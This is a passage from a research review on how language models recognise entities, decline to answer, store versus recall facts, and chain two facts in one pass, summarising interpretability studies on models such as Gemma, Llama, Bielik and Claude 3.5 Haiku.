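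Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked whether the two features matter at the strengths they reach on ordinary prompts. They took the feature's value from a question about an unknown name and copied it into a matching question about a known name. They then calculated how much of the usual difference in refusals came with it:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{R_{\text{known, with copied value}} - R_{\text{known}}}{R_{\text{unknown}} - R_{\text{known}}}$$

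Each *R* is the rate at which the model declines to answer. Suppose a model declines 10% of questions about known names and 60% about unknown ones. If copying the value raises the rate for known names to 15%, the feature accounts for 5 points of the 50-point gap, or 0.1.

In Gemma 2 2B, Che and Li reproduced both the separation between known and unknown names and the strong effect of steering. But copying natural values of either feature transferred only a small fraction of the difference in refusals. The model was also less accurate when they asked about things by a rare alias instead of the common name, and setting the known-name feature to its value for the common name did not restore accuracy. A separate refusal direction did have an effect at natural values, so the test could detect an effect.

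Recognition could still influence refusals through many features at once, so Che and Li tried a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value across had a strong effect on refusals, but removing it had a weak one. The pattern was reversed in Gemma. Several components may carry the same information, so that removing one changes little. This could also help explain why removing the unknown-name direction from the whole model had a large effect in Ferrando and colleagues' work, since that edit affects far more than one feature at one token.

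These results weaken the case that the published features cause refusals in normal use. They matter less to someone who only wants to read the features, because the features then only need to track whether the model recognises a name.

### Other models and languages

Several groups have since built attribution graphs for small open models. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, reported that this work had reproduced many of the original findings, including that a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas identifies Texas as a step towards answering Austin. The small-model results they describe cover two-hop questions, grammar and spelling, but not the default refusal.

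A forum post titled *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* comes closer to testing this directly. Its author used the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has no default refusal, and found 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin. Adding these features to the Batkin prompt at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction, but adding them at five times normal strength lowered it to 1.6%. The set probably includes features for basketball itself, so this result does not isolate recognition. Removing the features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing the same number of random features had about the same effect. The author also found no small core of features shared across famous people, since removing the 106 features common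 to three of them had less effect than removing random ones.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides stronger evidence that recognition extends to other models and languages. Brzezinka trained probes on twelve models from four families, using the names of 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. The probes separated real names from invented ones in every family. In the models trained extensively on Polish text, the probe's score also rose with Wikipedia page views, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model, so recognition seems to come in degrees that depend on the model's training text.

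Brzezinka also changed the question from Polish to English while keeping the names the same. Across the six models tested, probes trained in one language kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC in the other. On names the probes had not seen in training, those for the Polish Bielik models kept at least 98%, but those for the two Gemma-4 models kept only 74% to 93%. The experiment gives little evidence about names that change between languages or scripts.

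Only Gemma-4-12B regularly declined to answer. Steering it along a familiarity direction raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100% and lowered refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. Among unfamiliar names, however, the familiarity score barely predicted which ones the model would decline to discuss, although later layers did contain that information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that one late-layer direction is enough to start a refusal in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. Recognizing a name and declining to answer therefore seem to be separate steps, and training seems to determine how strongly they are linked.

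### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

A default refusal that familiar names turn off can fail when the model recognizes a person but lacks the fact that the user asked for.

Lindsey and colleagues examined this with two requests for a paper by a named researcher. In one, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about Josh Batson, a member of their group, and it replied that it could not confidently name a paper. The "can't answer" features were active and none of the known-answer features were. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, the model stopped refusing and invented a paper.

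Without any intervention, the model wrongly credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper, "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active here too, and suppressed the "can't answer" and unknown-name features. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited the known-answer and known-entity features, the suppressed features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

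Karpathy's name appears to have turned off the default refusal, although the model could not reliably name one of his papers. The model then gave a plausible title from his field. The label "known answer" is therefore too strong for these features. They were active even though the model did not know the answer, apparently because it recognised the person. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism involves any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or just a guess based on whom the question is about.

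The features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so an observer might catch such errors by setting a higher threshold. A single case can't show whether that would work. The weaker activity could equally mean that Karpathy is less famous, in which case a higher threshold would also flag correct answers about moderately famous people.

Ferrando and colleagues' definition of a known name allows for the same gap. They collected six attributes for films, including the director, the release date and the cast. A film could count as known if the model got two of these right and the other four wrong. They also found another feature, in an earlier Gemma chat model, that relates more directly to the answer. It is active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its activation at the end of a question, before the model had answered,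 separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.732, which is useful but far from reliable.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured recognition and accuracy for the same names in four Bielik models. The names included 42 famous athletes and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka asked the models who each person was, sampled five answers per athlete, and counted an athlete as correct only if all five answers were correct. Strict grading allowed no factual errors, while lenient grading allowed harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit.

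| Model size | AUROC of a probe for famous vs invented athletes | Famous athletes correct, strict | Famous athletes correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly but could rarely describe the people correctly. A typical error was to identify the footballer Robert Lewandowski and then credit him with a world championship he never won. The probes did just as well at separating famous athletes from obscure real ones, which is a harder test than separating famous names from invented ones. So although invented names can look slightly odd to a model, odd spelling can't explain the result.

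Probes predicting whether an answer about a famous athlete would be correct gave uneven results. The best AUROC was 0.929, from a comparison with only nine athletes with incorrect answers. In the most evenly balanced comparison, it was 0.584, lower than the 0.677 that the same procedure reached on shuffled labels. The Bielik models refused only twice in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

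The same gap can affect either hop of a two-hop question. If the question asks for the capital of the state containing the invented town of Velmora, an unknown-name feature may be active at "Velmora", which would be a useful warning. But if the model guesses that the state is California, the bridge entity is very familiar, even though the bridging fact is false. In the example of the physicist with a long career in California, the model recognises both the person and the state but can still be wrong about the birthplace.

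Asked to name a paper by Tesla's former head of AI, a model might correctly identify him as Karpathy but fail on the second hop, naming a paper he didn't write. It recognises Karpathy's name but lacks the fact that links him to a paper he did write.

The bridge entity is also hard to check this way, because Ferrando and colleagues selected their features at the last token of a written name, and the bridge entity has no such token. Their results therefore don't show that a recognition feature would respond to a Texas or a California that is represented only in the model's hidden states.

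## Facts that are stored but do not come out

A model can recognise a name and still get a fact about it wrong. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing. Suppose someone asks a model which band made its debut at the Boardwalk, a music club in Manchester, and it names a band other than Oasis, the right answer. The model may never have learned this fact, or it may have stored it and failed to retrieve it for this question.

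A model that has stored a bridging fact may supply the right bridge entity when the question changes, while a model that lacks the fact can only guess. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates encoding (whether a model has stored a fact) from recall (whether the model produces it in answer to a given question). The method uses only the model's responses, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-5.

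### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia articles. Each fact links a subject to an object that comes later in the text. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. For example, according to one article, three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The direct question asks for the bassist, and the reverse question asks for the band.

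They sampled eight responses to each prompt and had another model grade them. The grade of a question *q* is the share of correct answers among the responses that the grader could call correct or incorrect:

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Here *c* counts correct responses and *i* counts incorrect ones. Vague, partly correct and missing answers don't count.

A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of two prompts that resemble its training text. The first is the article's text, cut off just before the object, for the model to continue. The second gives the same passage but ends with a question. A model knows a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions asked without the passage. Two of these are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one question worded like the article and one in everyday language.

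Here is how a model might do on the Love and Money fact, with made-up counts:

| Prompt | Correct | Incorrect | Not gradable | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Article followed by a question | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Direct, article's wording | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Direct, everyday wording | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Reverse, article's wording | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
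| Reverse, everyday wording | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.25 |

The model counts as encoding the fact because it passes the first prompt, and one pass is enough. Its grade on the second prompt is exactly 0.5, which is not a pass. The model does not count as knowing the fact, because it fails the last question. Someone who had asked only the direct questions would have concluded that the model knew the fact.

Calderon and colleagues also ran the four ordinary questions with thinking, where the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. If thinking raised the last grade above 0.5 and the other three stayed above 0.5, the fact would be one that the model can recall only with thinking. They never allowed thinking on the two encoding prompts, because a model might then work out the answer from other facts.

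### How much models store and recall

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each, including four multiple-choice ones. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and collected more than 4 million responses. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, which were among the strongest available at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33%. The table gives results for some of the models, as percentages of all facts:

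| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The smallest model's errors are mostly on facts it has not encoded, while most of the strongest models' errors are on facts they have encoded.

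Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two prompts, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. If it passed each prompt independently 90% of the time, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even though no prompt was harder than another. But random variation between responses is unlikely to be the main cause. When Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.99, so that a single wrong response failed a prompt, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts.

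The effect of thinking is better evidence that recall is a separate problem from storage. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they did not encode. The questions need no chain of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model find an answer it already has.

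In models trained to think, thinking increased the number of questions they answered correctly on almost every attempt. This suggests that thinking does more than make answers more varied, which would raise the chance that one of them is right but would not make a model consistently correct. Consistency got worse in Gemma 3, which was not trained to think and did so only because the prompt told it to.

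Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helps models recall single facts that they could otherwise hardly ever produce. They think this happens partly because the extra tokens let the model do more computation, and partly because recalling related facts primes the answer. The second process carries a risk, since a model's final answer was more likely to be wrong when it had invented a fact during its reasoning.

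### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall fails more often for rare facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking helped more with the rare facts, adding 20 points compared with 11 for the popular ones.

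Calderon and colleagues conclude that strong models have stored most rare facts but have trouble retrieving them. Their definitions probably exaggerate the contrast between storage and retrieval. When nearly every fact passes, requiring only one pass out of two hides differences in difficulty, while requiring four out of four magnifies them.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) offers a different explanation for errors on rare topics, which is that models have too few parameters to store all the facts. It reports that a curve based on model size and on how common a topic is in the training data explained about 60% of the variation in how well 16 models recalled scholarly references. The explanation fits the small models in WikiProfile, which had not stored most of the facts. For large models, the curve doesn't show whether rare facts are missing or stored but hard to reach, because recall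 would rise with frequency in either case.

Reversed questions are harder for nearly all the models. GPT-5 could answer both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74%. Researchers call this the reversal curse. One explanation is that a model trained on "A is B" never learns the link from B back to A. Calderon and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice versions of the same questions. In this format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. If the models had no link from B to A, they should have struggled here too. However, a model can also find the right option by ruling out the others, so choosing the correct answer is weaker evidence of a stored fact than producing it.

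This affects two-hop questions because the first hop often starts from a description. A question about Tesla's former head of AI requires the model to get from the job to the name Karpathy, but much of its training text may go from the name to the job. The model could answer "What was Karpathy's job at Tesla?" correctly and still invent a bridge entity when given only the job. A test of whether it knows the bridging fact should ask in the same direction as the two-hop question. A model that passes this test may still fail to combine the fact with another.

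### Supplying the first token

If a model has stored an answer but can't retrieve it, a small hint might be enough to bring it out. Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) with First-Token Cueing, which starts the model's response with the first token of the right answer and lets the model continue. They used 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters and three sets of English trivia and search questions. Their main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, because the hint would be the whole of a one-token answer.

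Supplying the first token as a cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors. In all but the three weakest models, the share was at least 40% and did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The cue also turned some right answers into wrong ones (5.5% of them in Llama 3.1 8B), but every model gained far more right answers than it lost.

Giving the model the first token of an answer helps only if that token is correct. A random first token lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average, and the most probable wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama 3.1 models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correct first token fixed more errors than all longer hints combined, so the model could often finish an answer once it had the right start.

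However, the first token also gives away information. A model that is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without having stored the fact. Sok and colleagues designed a control to separate this from recognition:

1. They selected questions for which the right first token was not among the model's likely choices, defined as the top tokens that together had 95% of the probability.
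2. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities.
3. They gave each question its own first token and its partner's. A question about Paris and one about London would each get both "P" and "L", so every token was right for one question and wrong for the other.
4. They compared how confidently the model continued from each token, using the average uncertainty of the continuation. For the main comparison, they kept only cases in which the model had originally given the two tokens similar probabilities.

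The four models tested were more confident after the right token than after the wrong one in 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. If the cue only narrowed down the options, a model should continue from "P" and "L" with equal confidence. Either token usually made the model abandon its original answer, so the difference was in how it continued.

This shows that the models recognise some right answers that they had not considered, but the effect is modest and can't be used to tell whether a model had stored any particular fact. The answer types were also broad, so in a question about a Japanese novelist, the start of a Japanese name may fit better than the start of an English one even if the model has not stored who wrote the book. Narrower types gave a similar result in Llama 3.1 8B, but they may not completely rule out this explanation.

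Reasoning provides a second check because, unlike First-Token Cueing, it doesn't reveal any of the answer. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B reason through each question 16 times. At least one attempt was right for 59% of the questions it had originally got wrong. First-Token Cueing corrected 60% of the errors in this group but only 27% of the other errors. The two methods therefore tend to recover the same facts, although the 27% may include many guesses based on the hint.

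The models could rarely find the right start to an answer by themselves. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B generate an answer beginning with each letter and digit, then selected the one it gave the highest probability. At least one of the 36 answers was right for 64% of questions, but this selection raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%. The selected answer usually had the same start as the one the model would have given anyway.

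### What first-token entropy predicts

Sok and colleagues also measured how uncertain each model was about its first token. They used entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it:

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log p(t)$$

Here *p(t)* is the probability of each possible first token *t*. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and dropped sharply afterwards. The first token's entropy predicted whether the answer was correct almost as well as the average entropy over the whole answer. Across the 16 models, its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.83.

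Entropy predicts errors but does not show what caused them. A model may be uncertain because it has no answer or because it can't settle on one it has stored. The rank of the correct answer's first token among the model's predictions is a better guide to the cause. Cueing corrected 66% of errors when that token ranked second to fifth, compared with 30% when it ranked below 1,000th. Finding this rank, however, requires already knowing the correct answer.

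Low entropy doesn't prove that a fact is stored, either. In the earlier example with made-up votes, treating each candidate as one token, the entropy is 1.15 for Velmora and 0.77 for Dallas, but only 0.24 for the wrong answer about the physicist. In a two-hop question, the model also never writes down the bridge entity, so it has no first token to measure. Entropy at the start of the answer reflects both hops together.

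*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct responses, can make a model reliably give right answers that initially had a low probability. The training reinforces correct answers that the model already produces occasionally, so it does not need to add new facts. It can't help with answers that the model never produces.

### Right answers that a model never gives

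Some stored answers may not appear even in a very large number of attempts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for them in the hidden states of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers to a question:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores above the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

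The value depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use the model's output probabilities, either for the answer itself or for the word "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every external score does.

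One example asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were right, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's answer probabilities put "BMW" far ahead and ordered only three pairs correctly, so *K* was 0.375. Asking the model to judge each answer gave 0.625. The probe scored both right answers above all the wrong ones, so its *K* was 1. But its highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, so a detector that accepted answers above 0.5 would have rejected all six.

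Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if the model had not produced it. Internal knowledge was higher than external knowledge in all three models, by a relative 40% on average, 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

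Those cases are the strongest sign here that a stored fact can be almost impossible to bring out by asking. Some of them could still be luck, especially if the model produced only a few different wrong answers for the right one to outrank. The probe may also have learned which names are plausible authors or record labels in general. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) object in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in output probabilities, although they tested logic problems rather than factual recall.

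### Can responses show that a fact is stored?

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a familiar context. Researchers can use this test to compare models whose parameters are not public, but it can count a fact as encoded when it isn't, or miss one that is.

A model that has not stored a fact might still pass by guessing from the passage, which averages more than 100 words. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that should be hard to guess and did not appear in the passage. Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14% of facts, so the passages do not simply reveal the answers. A stronger model could still infer more from the same text, which would inflate its encoding rate.

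Failing both prompts doesn't prove that a fact is absent either, since another prompt might have worked. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use a broader test, which counts a fact as accessible if the model answers correctly under any of a set of rewordings, instructions and sampling settings that add no hints. Adding prompts can only move errors from inaccessible to accessible, so the measured inaccessible share is an upper limit on the true share. The labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings. Kim and colleagues note that no outside test can distinguish a fact that is absent from one that is stored but impossible to retrieve.

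A test that accepts any correct answer also counts lucky guesses. For the typical error that Kim and colleagues classified as accessible, Gemma was right on only 17% of rewordings and Llama on 13%. Even those rates would be hard to reach by guessing if the answer were an obscure author. But if the question asks for a bridging fact, such as which US state a town is in, a model that guesses among a few large states could easily be right once in ten attempts. A fair test would have to compare how often the model names the correct state with how often it names that same state for invented towns.

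Training data can provide a check independent of the model's answers. *LUMOS* (2026) compared facts that were in a model's training data with facts that were not. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, probes detected more knowledge than the answers showed, but only for facts in the training data. This supports the view that some rare facts are stored but not expressed. However, most developers do not publish their training data, and a model may not store every fact in it.

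The most convincing behavioural evidence that a model has stored a single bridging fact is that it correctly answers several differently worded questions whose answers are hard to guess. Repeated failure is less informative because the model may still have stored the fact, even though it could not supply it when asked in those ways.

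## How two facts are chained in one pass

A model that can recall two facts separately still has to combine them to answer a two-hop question. If it writes nothing before the answer, it must do this in a single pass through its layers. The leading explanation is the sequential account, in which earlier layers find the bridge entity (the one that links the two facts) and later layers use it to find the answer.

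In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the phrase "the performer of Imagine" describes the bridge entity, John Lennon, without naming him. According to the sequential account:

1. Early layers look up the performer and add information about Lennon to the hidden state at the last token of the phrase, "Imagine".
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the final token, "is".
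3. Later layers use it to look up Lennon's spouse, and the model outputs "Yoko Ono".

The model looks up two facts in sequence, using the result of the first lookup as the subject of the second. The second lookup can't start until the first has produced something, and both must finish before the model runs out of layers. The transformer's design doesn't force it to work this way. The words "the spouse of" come before "Imagine", so the model could in principle retrieve Yoko Ono at "Imagine" without first retrieving Lennon.

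### Testing each hop separately

Yang and colleagues looked for each hop in three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. For the first hop, they changed either the song or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'") so that the prompt described somebody else, then compared the recall score (their logit-lens measure of the bridge entity) between the original and changed prompts. If the model were not identifying Stevie Wonder from the phrase, the original prompt would score higher only half the time. At the best layer, the original scored higher for 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion one when they changed the song or other subject, and for 63% and 76% when they changed the relation.

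For the second hop, they asked whether the model answers the two-hop prompt more like the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" when it recalls Stevie Wonder more strongly. They measured the similarity of the two answers with a consistency score:

$$C = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2), \qquad H(q, p) = -\sum_t p(t)\log q(t)$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the model's probabilities for the next token *t* after the one-hop and two-hop prompts. Suppose only two tokens were possible, and the model gave "Lula" a probability of 80% after the one-hop prompt and 30% after the two-hop prompt. The consistency would be −1.11. Raising the 30% to 40% would increase it to −0.95.

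Yang and colleagues then moved the hidden state at the end of the phrase very slightly in the direction that most increased the recall score *R*:

$$h' = h + \alpha \nabla_h R(h)$$

If the second hop uses the bridge entity, consistency should rise as *α* increases from zero. At the best layer, it again rose for more prompts than the 50% expected by chance: 64% in the smallest of the three models, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest. So the second hop, unlike the first, did not become more reliable with model size.

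In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts when the researchers changed the subject, compared with 25% by chance. This joint figure adds little to the separate ones, because two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time. Results also varied widely by type of question. For questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem, the largest model passed the first-hop test on every prompt and the second-hop test on 82%.

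These tests measure only the direction of a change, so a tiny rise in consistency counts as much as a large one. They also cover one token and one layer at a time. They are evidence that a route through the bridge entity exists, but not that it usually determines the answer.

### Locating the bridge entity and the answer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the order of events that the sequential account predicts. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts and, to reduce shortcuts, removed those that a model could answer without the subject or without the first relation. For each of six models, they then compared prompts where the model answered both the two-hop question and the first hop correctly with prompts where it answered each hop correctly separately but failed the two-hop question.

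They read hidden states with Patchscopes and checked whether the resulting text named the bridge entity or the answer. The table gives the share of cases where it did, with the average layer of the first success in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at end of phrase, correct cases | Bridge entity at end of phrase, failed cases | Answer at final token, correct cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
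| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% (8.9) | 41% (9.1) | 73% (16.2) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% (7.7) | 48% (7.4) | 71% (16.9) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% (8.9) | 46% (11.9) | 74% (13.5) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% (27.1) | 57% (29.2) | 86% (30.7) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% (5.4) | 78% (4.9) | 80% (14.1) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% (5.0) | 61% (6.3) | 77% (13.5) |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared at the end of the phrase in an earlier layer than the answer appeared at the final token, as the sequential account predicts. The gap was about nine layers in Llama 2 13B but less than four of the 80 layers in Llama 3 70B.

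Biran and colleagues tested the step in between by blocking attention from the final token to the end of the phrase, seven layers at a time, and by looking for signs of the bridge entity at the final token. At least one of these methods detected information passing between the two tokens in 78% to 97% of correct cases, mostly in the middle layers. In the last step, both MLPs and attention promoted the model's answer, but MLPs did so more often.

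Biran and colleagues suspected that the model fails some questions because it finds the bridge entity too late. Early layers hold the knowledge needed to look up Lennon's spouse, but the layers that remain after the model identifies Lennon may not hold it. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failed cases than in correct ones, though by only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B. In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier in failed cases.

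The researchers tested the idea with back-patching, which lets the model use its earlier layers again. They recorded a token's hidden state at a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted that state at the same token in an earlier layer. This adds no outside information because the state comes from the model's own processing of the prompt. Depending on the model, back-patching produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of failed cases when applied at the end of the phrase, and in 36% to 62% when applied at the final token.

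These figures count a case as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so trying them all might sometimes produce the right answer by luck. A useful comparison would be how often the same search produces a particular wrong answer of the same type, such as another musician's spouse. Back-patching shows that many failures are recoverable from the model's own states, which is consistent with a late first hop but doesn't prove it.

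### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the bridge entity by intervening on the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features together promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

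The researchers then inhibited each group of features, setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals made the model name things that were not capitals. The model therefore seems to identify the state and the kind of answer needed along partly separate paths.

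To change the bridge entity from Texas to California, researchers first ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) concludes from this that the model combines separate facts and does not just repeat a memorized answer.

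That conclusion is reasonable for this prompt, with two qualifications. The swap shows that the California features can determine the answer when the Texas features are strongly suppressed, but it doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" came from the shortcut. Also, the swaps that inserted places other than US states needed stronger activation, which may be because those places fit less well into a computation set up for state capitals.

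Other researchers have found similar results in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *ADAG* (2026), which describes a method for labeling attribution graphs automatically, steering a cluster of neurons labeled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" with a probability of 52.7%, followed by Oklahoma at 22.1% and Atlanta at 11.8%. Steering clusters with labels such as "western state capitals" left Austin at about 96%. Austin was still the most probable answer after steering the "Dallas Texas" cluster, so either some of the Texas signal survived or another route supplied the answer.

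The intermediate step also appears beyond a few chosen prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* examined 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. An automated pipeline found a group of features for the bridge entity in the attribution graphs for 97 questions, and human reviewers found them in two more. However, questions about capitals may be unusually favorable cases, because the bridge entities are famous and the second hop is easy.

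### Heads that carry the bridge entity

If the bridge entity forms at one token and the answer at another, some attention heads must move information between them. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) searched for these heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, using questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They kept a question only if the model could answer each hop separately.

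They estimated how important each head was for three kinds of question: the first hop alone, the full two-hop question, and the second hop alone with the bridge entity named. They combined these into a score for each head *a*:

$$\text{score}(a) = z(I_{\text{first}}) + z(I_{\text{two-hop}}) - z(I_{\text{second}})$$

Each *I* is the head's importance on one kind of question, and *z* converts it to a common scale. The subtraction lowers the score of heads that are just as useful when the question gives the bridge entity, because these heads need not carry an inferred one.

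Kim and colleagues took the heads that scored highly in all five languages, then replaced each one's output with its average over other prompts. They kept a head only if this made the right answer less likely. This left 70 of 5,120 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen. The Llama heads were mostly between layers 14 and 38 of 80, while the Qwen heads were later, peaking between layers 47 and 57.

Removing all the shared heads together reduced the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 2 to 8, depending on the model and language. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers changed it by at most about 5%. Part of this difference arises because the researchers had already discarded heads whose removal did no harm. They also ran this test only on two-hop questions, so the results don't establish whether the heads are specific to chaining.

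Strengthening the heads gives more independent evidence. Kim and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, and doubled the output of the shared heads. This corrected an average of 45.3% of the failures in Llama and 25.3% in Qwen, compared with 10.2% and 5.4% when they doubled the output of random heads. The model could already answer both hops separately in the language of the question, so a missing fact did not cause these failures.

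The evidence that the heads work by carrying the bridge entity is weaker. The researchers also found smaller sets of heads specific to each language, and they used Patchscopes to check for the bridge entity in those sets but not in the shared heads. For a Korean question about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, Patchscopes produced a description of Australia. But it read the whole layer's hidden state, not the head's output alone, and a head passed if just one of several trials succeeded.

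It is also unclear why amplification helps. The strength of the shared heads' outputs differed by only about 1% between the model's correct and failed answers. Weak outputs therefore don't seem to cause the failures, although the outputs could still point in the wrong direction.

### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

Liu and colleagues question whether models really work through the hops in order. Most earlier evidence came from two-hop questions, so they used MQuAKE, a dataset with questions of up to four hops and the correct entity for every step. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and sorted the questions into three groups:

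- Correct: the model answers the full question and every single-hop question correctly.
- Incorrect: it answers every single-hop question correctly but gets the full question wrong.
- Missing: it gets the full question and at least one single-hop question wrong.

These groups leave out cases where the model answers the full question correctly but gets a single-hop question wrong, which suggest shortcuts. The last column below shows how often the model answered the full question correctly when it could answer all of its single-hop questions.

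| Model | Hops | Correct | Incorrect | Missing | Correct when all hops known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 298 | 562 | 44% |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 366 | 605 | 27% |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 178 | 460 | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 420 | 301 | 59% |
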